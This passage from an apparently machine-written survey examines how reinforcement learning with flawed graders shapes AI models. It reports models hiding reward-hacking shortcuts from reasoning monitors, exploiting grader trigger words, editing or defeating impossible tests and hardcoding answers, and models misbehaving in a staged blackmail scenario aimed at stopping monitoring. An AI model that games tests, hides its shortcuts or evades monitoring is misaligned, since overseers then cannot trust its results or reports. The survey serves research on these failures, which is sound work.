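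Another approach is to make the model produce something that the grader can check. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) studies agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in region by region, with a limit on the number of turns. Training for an earlier agent, DeepEyes, counted runs that went over the limit as failures, which discourages long searches. Training for another, Mini-o3, left those runs out, so the agent never learned what to do when its turns ran out. When Mini-o3 was limited to four turns instead of 32, its accuracy on a set of hard questions fell from 48.0 to 26.5 percent, because it often kept zooming in until the system cut it off.

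When an agent exceeds its turn limit, AdaTurn goes back to the last point before that happened and tells the agent that it has no more turns and must give its best answer. The grader scores this forced answer like any other. With four turns, AdaTurn got 47.6 percent on questions of medium difficulty, compared with 36.7 percent for Mini-o3. With 32 turns the two were almost equal, at 51.0 and 50.4 percent. Liang, Huang and colleagues also told the agent its limit and varied the limit during training, so forced answers don't account for the whole gain. But every variant they tried with forced answers beat Mini-o3 at four turns.

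A forced answer shows how well the agent can do with the evidence it has. We still don't know what it would have said with more time, but that is less useful to know if the agent will face limits in use. Forcing an answer won't work for every task. A half-finished refund, for example, has no best guess to grade, though the agent could learn to hand the case to a colleague before its time runs out.

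### Crashes and timeouts

Failures of the surrounding system come closest to style C, so leaving them out is easier to defend. *AgentCPM-Explore* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small research agent that relies on web searches and other online tools. The training software checks for tool timeouts, server error codes and unusual delays. If a run fails and the software traces the failure to one of these, it drops the run or gives it a neutral score. Otherwise the agent might learn to avoid a good search strategy because a website was down.

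Chen and colleagues report that training collapsed quickly without this filter. They don't show the curves, because the collapses came from an early period when their systems were less reliable and the setup was different. They tested two other filters in the final setup. One leaves out runs that failed because of formatting errors, and the other leaves out very long failures and very short successes. Removing either filter made the agent's performance fall during training. Chen and colleagues think small models are especially sensitive to penalties on correct steps.

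The rule for system failures applies only to runs that failed, so it can inflate the success rate. Suppose a tool times out in 30 of 100 runs for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent succeeds in 42 of the 70 normal runs and 15 of the 30 with a timeout. Its success rate is 57 percent if all runs count, and 60 percent if the developer drops every run with a timeout. If the developer drops only the 15 timeout runs that failed, the rate is 57 out of 85, or 67 percent. An approach that often runs into timeouts can therefore look better than it is. Dropping every run with a timeout avoids this problem when the timeouts are random.

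A missing result may depend on the agent's behavior. An agent can cause a timeout by requesting far too much data, or a server error by sending a malformed request, and the error code is the same as in a real outage. The formatting errors that Chen and colleagues leave out are by definition the agent's own mistakes. Leaving them out protects the reasoning in the rest of the run, but it also removes any direct penalty for making them.

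Developers can check for this by tracking the share of runs they leave out. If crashes are random, that share should rise and fall with server problems and stay about the same across different ways of doing a task. If it rises during training without more server problems, the model is probably learning to produce runs that don't count. In the EasyPPO experiment on coding problems, the failure showed up in the share of truncated runs but not in the average score of finished runs.

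### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also remove evidence that the grader used to have. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they often mention taking a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the written reasoning.

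If two runs take the same shortcut, such a penalty gives a lower score to the one that mentions it, so training favors silence. The model can also avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly, but that is often harder.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that, over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

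Readers could easily mistake the 61 percent drop in cheating vocabulary for an equal drop in cheating. If the 26 percent increase fairly measures how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because it combines two different measures, but it suggests that the model changed its wording more than its willingness to mention shortcuts.

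The model could have mentioned shortcuts less often for another reason, such as learning to write more briefly. To check this, Google looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant during that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is limited because the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

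Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. A monitor that relied on that reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end.

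## Whether both problems are just label noise

The distinction between unknowable outcomes and broken specifications would matter less if wrong scores did little harm. Both problems leave some runs with the wrong score, and models can learn a lot from scores that are often wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40 percent of a model's training questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent when every reward was right. If other scoring errors do as little harm, developers can give every unsettled run some score and train for longer, instead of recovering lost logs or rewriting policies.

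### How J sets the pace

The best theoretical support for this view comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They consider a grader that makes two kinds of mistake at fixed rates. A false positive is a pass for a bad run, and a false negative is a failure for a good one. One number summarizes the grader:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of good runs that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad runs that pass. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that ignores the run has a J of 0, and one that passes bad runs more often than good ones has a negative J.

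We can see what J does in GRPO by looking at a single task, where p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and η is the learning rate.

1. A good answer scores 1 with a probability equal to the true-positive rate, and a bad answer scores 1 with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. Good answers therefore score J more than bad ones on average.
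2. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, which doesn't change this difference, and then divides by σ. The average advantage of a good answer is therefore J ÷ σ higher than that of a bad one.
3. Let z be the log odds of a bad answer, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The average update changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p) × J ÷ σ.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore:

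rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some good answers and some bad ones, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out, however small J is. If J is zero, the average update is zero, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J stays above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

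Suppose the refund company's logging fails on a random 30 percent of runs, and the grader flips a coin for those and grades the rest correctly. A good run passes with probability 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 and a bad run with probability 0.15, so J is 0.7. If the grader passed all the unlogged runs instead, those probabilities would be 1 and 0.3, and if it failed them all, they would be 0.7 and 0. J would still be 0.7 in both cases. On this theory, it hardly matters whether the developer passes, fails or guesses at the unknown runs.

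Rad and colleagues estimate the slowdown at roughly 1 ÷ J, or 1.4 times as many steps here. It gets worse late in training. Once the model is mostly right, a perfect grader gives nearly uniform scores, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the remaining signal. Coin flips keep the scores spread out, so the signal is amplified less. According to the equation, a model that starts out wrong half the time needs 1.6 times as many steps with the coin-flipping grader as with a perfect one to reach 10 percent wrong answers, and about three times as many to reach 1 percent.

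To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems and added random errors to the test results. The model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems before training. The table shows the averages over five training runs per setting:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
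| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly, but the experiment can't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as clean training, because every noisy setting was still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues leave the final result open. False positives also hurt training more than false negatives at the same J. This is consistent with the equation, because false positives spread the scores more when most answers are wrong.

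The theory has an exception for training with a KL penalty, which developers often add to GRPO to keep the model close to its starting version. Learning then stops where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. With a lower J, the model still gives more bad answers at that point, so noise does change where training ends.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes random errors, which depend only on whether a run is good. A *systematic error* depends on something else in the task or the answer, such as a format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid such an error.

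In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 steps, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. The right answers were easy to compute, so the researchers could train the models with a deliberately faulty grader and still track their true accuracy, which started at around 20 percent.

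They saw four outcomes. Training was ideal with a sound grader. In a *delay*, the model learned more slowly but ended up at a similar level. In a *plateau*, it improved and then stalled below that level, and in a *collapse*, it lost ability it had already had. The table gives each model's final accuracy on new questions:

| Error in the grader | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
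| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

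Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models found ways around them. In an extreme version, the grader marked every correct answer written in English as wrong. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If a grader rejected every answer in some subject, a model would have no way around it and would learn nothing in that subject. "Delayed" also understates the effect on OLMo, which was at 80.0 percent when training ended, still 13.5 points short.

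Systematic false positives did more damage. When the grader accepted answers within a set distance of the correct answer, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, which left almost nothing to compare. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that only answers on one side of the correct answer passed. This grader made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

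The two trigger words show why a low initial error rate is little protection. A model rewarded for "Certainly" started its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. It stopped improving because it was already getting full reward. A model rewarded for "python" began writing Python-like code that it couldn't run, then made up the output. Training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with the word.

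Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers are better than average. To test its influence, they trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear before they did harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of the original model's answers, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly. Its final accuracy was 2 percent. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9 percent of answers, and the model trained with it reached 89 percent accuracy.

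J can't predict such a collapse. Suppose a model does 90 percent of its sums in words, with 60 percent right, and writes code for the other 10 percent, with 5 percent right. A grader that passes all code has a false-positive rate of 21 percent, so its J is 0.79, higher than the coin-flipping grader's. But code always scores 1, while words average 0.6, so training favors code and accuracy falls toward 5 percent. J falls toward zero as code takes over, but it never becomes negative, because the grader still passes every right answer. If the errors were random, a positive J would mean that wrong answers kept getting rarer.

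The main patterns held in three repeats and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but the damage depends on whether the model produces the trigger word and how reliably the grader rewards it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" and learned normally. When the grader passed "python" answers only 80 percent of the time, training slowed severely but didn't fully collapse, and at 50 percent the models didn't exploit the word. With a perfect grader at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a perfect grader at every second step.

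The researchers planted these errors, but models also find such errors in real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a judge model tended to accept answers that began with stock phrases. By the end of training, 94 percent of the outputs from the model being trained were just "Thought Process:".

### The dispute over noise tolerance

The studies of errors in training reach conflicting conclusions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports little harm from moderate noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that earlier findings of noise tolerance are invalid. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from a real fault that the other two didn't study.

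| Study | Errors in training | Result compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 4 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All results for a task reversed 20% of the time | Within 1 point on coding problems |
| Zhu and Kang | Every reference answer wrong | 9 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
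| Zhang | Coding tests that miss bugs | 0.2 points lower |

Plesner and colleagues' result fits the prediction from J. When they reversed a task's test results, they reversed them for every run in the group, which flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the average update still points the right way, at 60 percent of its normal strength. They also drew new errors each time a task came up, so a task scored wrongly once was probably scored correctly the next time. Reversing individual runs instead of whole groups seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10 percent, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 without errors. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 90 test problems. For the 20 percent setting, the plausible range is from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

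The same paper includes an example of errors that did more harm. When a small judge model predicted the test results, the score of the model being trained peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. With a larger judge, the model reached 0.871. Plesner and colleagues trained only once with each judge. They also say that the random errors they tested don't represent a grader with persistent blind spots.

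Zhu and Kang's criticism begins with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues trained a model on supposedly wrong answers to math problems and reported accuracy within 5 percent of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had rejected a right answer because it was in a different format. After checking the whole dataset with AI models and by hand, they removed 16.4 percent of it. A model trained on the rest scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box.

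The dataset was clearly flawed, but that explains less than Zhu and Kang claim. Their average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100 percent. If the loss grows steadily in between, the 16.4 percent of right answers in the data would account for about 1.5 points of the roughly four-point gap between their result and the earlier one. Other differences in training may explain the rest. The flaw also doesn't affect the result of Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang object to that result because random reversals don't resemble the errors of a fixed, rule-based checker. The objection is fair, but it limits what the experiment shows without making it invalid.

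Both experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose gains are weak evidence that training tolerates errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues raised this model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from them, and they did little for other model families or made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Lv and colleagues used a related model, and their Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent of rewards, a level at which J is still 0.4.

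Zhu and Kang's evidence on real errors is more convincing. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and trained five models on each version. All five did worse when trained on the uncorrected version. A method designed to correct for noise didn't reliably help, and in the math experiments it failed even with the true error rate. The method assumes random errors, but these errors were tied to particular questions.

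On a question with a wrong reference answer, every right answer fails and one particular wrong answer passes, so J is zero or below for that question, however accurate the grader is on other questions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that the harm depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. If it doesn't, every run fails and the question is wasted. Wasted questions alone still lowered performance. Their model averaged 44.5 percent on six math benchmarks when 10 percent of the training set had such unreachable answers, and 36.1 percent when half did.

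If a reference answer is wrong and the model can produce it, training reinforces it. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's math data came from the model itself, so it could easily give them again, and the model earned 149 percent more reward on average than it did with correct references. Early in training, a model may still improve on mislabeled questions because of what it learns from correctly labeled ones. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy on both groups rise together at first, before accuracy on the mislabeled questions fell behind. A developer who looked only at early results could miss the problem.

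Zhang's experiment shows that a systematic error can also do little damage. It used MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with about three tests each. One group of models trained on those tests and another on a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The weak tests raised scores during training by 8.37 points, and close to half of the false positives had real bugs. On new tasks, however, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The share of false positives didn't grow over 400 steps of training, or when Zhang extended it to 800, and the models had made the same mistakes before training. The wrong programs varied from task to task, so there was apparently no general trick to learn. But Zhang trained only small models, and a larger one might find such a trick.

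Gupta and Joshi explain most of the conflicts among these results by the type of error. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning down, errors that the model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and errors tied to particular questions fall in between. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that involved training used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

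### Where the two problems fit

An unknowable outcome is plain label noise only if the evidence goes missing regardless of what the agent does. When logging fails at random, grading each affected run by coin flip adds random error, which mainly slows learning. Truncated runs don't quite meet this condition, because longer attempts are more likely to hit the limit.

If the agent can cause the gap, J is no longer a reliable guide. In the earlier example, the refund agent's style B succeeds less often than style A but hides 30 percent of its runs, all of them failures. If the agent uses the two styles equally often, the treatment of the hidden runs has these effects:

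| Hidden failures | J | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passed | 0.67 | 60% | 80% |
| Decided by a coin flip | 0.83 | 60% | 65% |
| Always failed | 1.00 | 60% | 50% |

If the grader always passes unknown outcomes, hiding a failure is rewarded just as the word "python" was. Deciding those cases by coin flip halves the reward, which was enough to protect the models in the "python" experiment but isn't enough here. Training would still favor the worse style, even though the coin-flip grader's J of 0.83 is higher than the 0.7 of the grader with random logging failures. The result of each flip is random, but the agent's behavior determines when the grader flips the coin.

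A broken specification causes systematic errors from the start, because a fixed test or rule gives the same verdict whenever the same case comes up. The SWE-bench test that looks for a function called `get_annotation` rejects every valid solution that uses another name, and more runs don't average the error away. The harm depends partly on whether the model can create the case itself. The refund agent doesn't choose which customers return gifts, so a wrong rule about gifts would mostly affect how it handles gifts. But an airline agent can choose to upgrade a ticket to get around a ban on changes. If the grader passes this workaround, training will make it more common wherever it works.

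With a specification gap, a label may be neither right nor wrong. J compares a grader's verdicts with the right ones, but a gift refund has no right verdict until the company decides whether to allow such refunds. Gupta and Joshi likewise separate a judge's errors from faults in its rubric, because a better judge fixes only the errors. If graders split at random over gifts, their verdicts favor neither refunding nor refusing, so the agent doesn't learn which the company would want. A developer can estimate J for the unlogged check by recovering a sample of the lost logs, but can't estimate it for gift refunds until the company decides.

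## What training learns from rubrics with gaps and tests that cannot be passed

A company that hasn't decided how to handle gifts can still train its refund agent, because the training software computes a score from whatever rules exist. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and a response's score is usually the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. A response loses no points for ignoring a requirement that nobody wrote down, so training will favor ignoring it whenever that makes a listed criterion easier to meet.

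### Good graders with an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished gaps in a rubric from a grader's mistakes in applying it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded others. They then checked the results with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training.

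To find misapplied criteria, the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured what share all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions, while with the strong grader it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or that only mentioned the right topic.

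To find out what the rubrics had left out, the researchers kept the three judges and took away the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent. The judges were equally capable in both conditions, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

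| Quality | Change from the original model |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The model had learned to put more into its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its rate on the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric's author can list what a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer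 might mislead or ramble.

Judges without a rubric also have biases. Their ratings for conciseness fell the most, so they may partly have been reacting to length. The researchers had compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, not on overall preferences. They also trained each setup once and didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help, so the link between lopsided rubrics and worse answers is a correlation. Still, the judges also gave lower ratings for factual correctness, which is hard to attribute to taste.

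A second rubric may not reveal the problem. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, until training ended. But those rubrics also put 76.1 percent of their weight on things a response should include, and judges without a rubric again preferred the original model.

A model trained on a fixed rubric also has time to find shortcuts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to separate medical questions every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. They then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, and graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining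 criteria to keep the comparison fair. With this change, Claude's score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Both graders used rubrics, so the decline mostly reflects misapplied criteria, and leaving out criteria at random can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

### Tests that contradict the instruction

A test can also require the wrong result. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such tests from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of short programming problems). In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

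Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the written task when it conflicted with the tests. An agent that does so fails the tests, so the ideal pass rate is zero. They call the actual pass rate the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Agents passed by editing the tests or by writing code that behaved differently when tested. The cheating rate leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed.

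It also depends heavily on the instructions. The loose versions only said to implement the task and leave the tests alone, and one of them also said to pass all tests. The strict version told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's pass rates on the conflicting tasks were:

| Instructions | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 92% | 66% |
| Strict | 1% | 54% |
| Strict, with a way to end the task by asking for a human | not reported | 9% |

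The last row suggests that the way the experiment handled stopping contributed to many of the passes. In the main SWE-bench runs, agents had a fixed number of turns and received a failure report after each unsuccessful submission, so an agent that stopped as instructed was sent back to work. *The Troy Moment* (2026) identifies continuing after the legitimate route has run out as a central precursor of reward hacking. Giving agents a way out lowered o3's rate from 49 to 12 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

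One objection to calling these passes cheating is that correcting a wrong test can be the right thing to do. In one task, an altered test required copying an object to produce a second version of a Python class, although Python keeps only one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored the correct requirement and explained why in a comment. Many software teams would welcome that change.

The reply is that the instructions forbade modifying the tests, in capital letters, and told the agent to stop and explain instead. Someone who wants to decide for themselves whether a test is wrong loses that decision if the agent edits the test, even if the edit is correct. This reply is convincing for the strict instructions but weak for the version that asked the agent to follow the specification and also pass all tests, because no agent could do both.

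The cheating rate also counts corrections like this one together with code written to satisfy a false test, which is worse because it makes the program wrong. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mainly by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Other passes are hard to classify. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent did what the test required and cited backward compatibility, and a monitor model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task. Ordinary SWE-bench tests often check requirements that the description omits, so an agent may have good reason to treat a test as evidence of what the maintainers want.

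Accidental defects seem to have a similar effect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 LiveCodeBench problems, nine of which turned out to have tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents wrote the expected answers directly into their code on four, three and two of those nine problems, but each did so at most 2.1 percent of the time on the other 145. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, and Gabor and colleagues report that it is often unclear what counts as reward hacking on these problems.

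### What carries over from training on impossible tasks

When developers train on a task like this without noticing the defect, the honest runs all fail. If one run in a group of four passes by defeating the test, its advantage is +1.73 and each honest run's is −0.58. If no run defeats the test, every advantage is zero, so training on an impossible test can teach a model only how to get around it.

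Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. The models that learned to do this did it nearly every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in unrelated staged scenarios, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that never learned to defeat the tests showed no such change.

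The instructions during training made a large difference. In some runs, the prompt also said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a method developers call *inoculation prompting*. These models still hacked the tests, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. The scores were the same in both kinds of run, so how a model behaved elsewhere seems to depend on whether it was breaking a rule when it earned them.

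Teaching the same idea beforehand didn't work. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find vulnerabilities. The models came to describe reward hacking favorably. But after learning to defeat the tests, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

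Other studies found less spillover. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an earlier open replication of such experiments, found misalignment that varied between settings. Jose and Stastny note that it found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model's pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. Its results on other tests of misbehavior got slightly worse, but extreme misalignment stayed near zero.

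Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether training on written principles would keep a model from learning to cheat. Before training in the coding environments, they trained some models to follow rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on impossible tests, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the rules in conversation. But on text tasks unlike the training environments, they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model. Across these studies, cheating spreads more reliably to similar coding tasks than to other kinds of misbehavior, where the effect seems to depend on the model and the setup.

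### Five responses to an unforeseen case

A developer who discovers a gap or a contradiction can apply the letter of the rule, apply its purpose, exclude the run, amend the rule for later runs, or reward the model for reporting the defect. The refund agent shows how these differ. Suppose it makes four runs at the gift case. In two it pays the refund, in one it refuses, and in one it hands the case to a colleague and notes that the policy doesn't mention gifts. The resulting advantages are:

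| Response | Each refund | Refusal | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (the program finds every required step) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Purpose, if the grader thinks gifts should qualify | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Purpose, if the grader thinks only the buyer should be paid | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Exclude | none | none | none |
| Amend for later runs | none yet | none yet | none yet |
| Reward the report | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

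Applying a rubric exactly as written takes little effort, is predictable, and happens by default when nobody notices the gap. It teaches the model that anything the rules fail to prohibit is allowed, as with the padded medical answers. It may also teach the model to interpret rules narrowly. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as math problems. The models they had first trained on written rules argued that the rules didn't apply before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The reward in that experiment went directly against a rule, so the result shows only what a model may do when its score and its rules conflict.

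Applying the purpose can teach the intended behavior, but only if the grader correctly guesses what the purpose is. In their study of statutory interpretation, He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that courts can consult records of why a legislature passed a law, while the written principles that AI companies train on usually have no such record. All five of their judge models leaned toward broad readings of 56 such principles when given no instructions on how to interpret them. Broad readings can go too far. In one exchange they describe, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid letting humans come to harm. After a passenger told it about a lockdown for a deadly virus, it decided to lock a couple in the elevator to keep them safe.

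Courts limit this freedom with the *absurdity doctrine*, which lets a judge depart from the text only when following it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. A grader could use the same threshold. The grader would then pass the 4,000-yen refund, which exceeded a cap written as 100 with no currency, but could not use the threshold to decide the gift case, where reasonable people disagree.

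When a model can pass a test improperly, grading by the test's purpose means penalizing the runs that do so. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared such penalties with inoculation prompting in a small model, and the best methods performed about as well as training in an environment that couldn't be hacked. But a grader can only penalize the improper passes it recognizes. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, monitor models caught only 42 to 65 percent of them, and the rest would still earn full marks.

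Excluding the run is safer here than it was for hidden failures. Every run of the gift case has the same gap in the rubric, so the developer drops the whole group and has no reason to favor one kind of run over another. The model learns nothing about gifts, right or wrong. Exclusion is less safe if the model can create the unforeseen case itself, as the airline agent did by upgrading a ticket. If the developer drops only the runs with the upgrade, an agent that would otherwise fail can upgrade to avoid the failing score. Exclusion can also remove a lot of data if it applies wherever judges disagree. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

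### Amending the rubric

An amendment settles future cases as well, but the developer has to check that the new wording still requires the right behavior. In a study by He and colleagues, a model rewrote five principles on which different methods of interpretation had given conflicting verdicts. On a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split), average disagreement fell from 0.34 to 0.04. One principle had required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version required only that it not "promote or condone" them. The new wording is easier to apply because it requires less: a response that never mentions torture clearly passes. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

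*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from the problem of graders giving unearned credit, and revises rubrics while the model trains. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a grader had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. Vague wording is sometimes part of the cause. A general remark that guidelines vary by region might meet the criterion "considers the patient's location", but it would not meet "asks for the patient's location".

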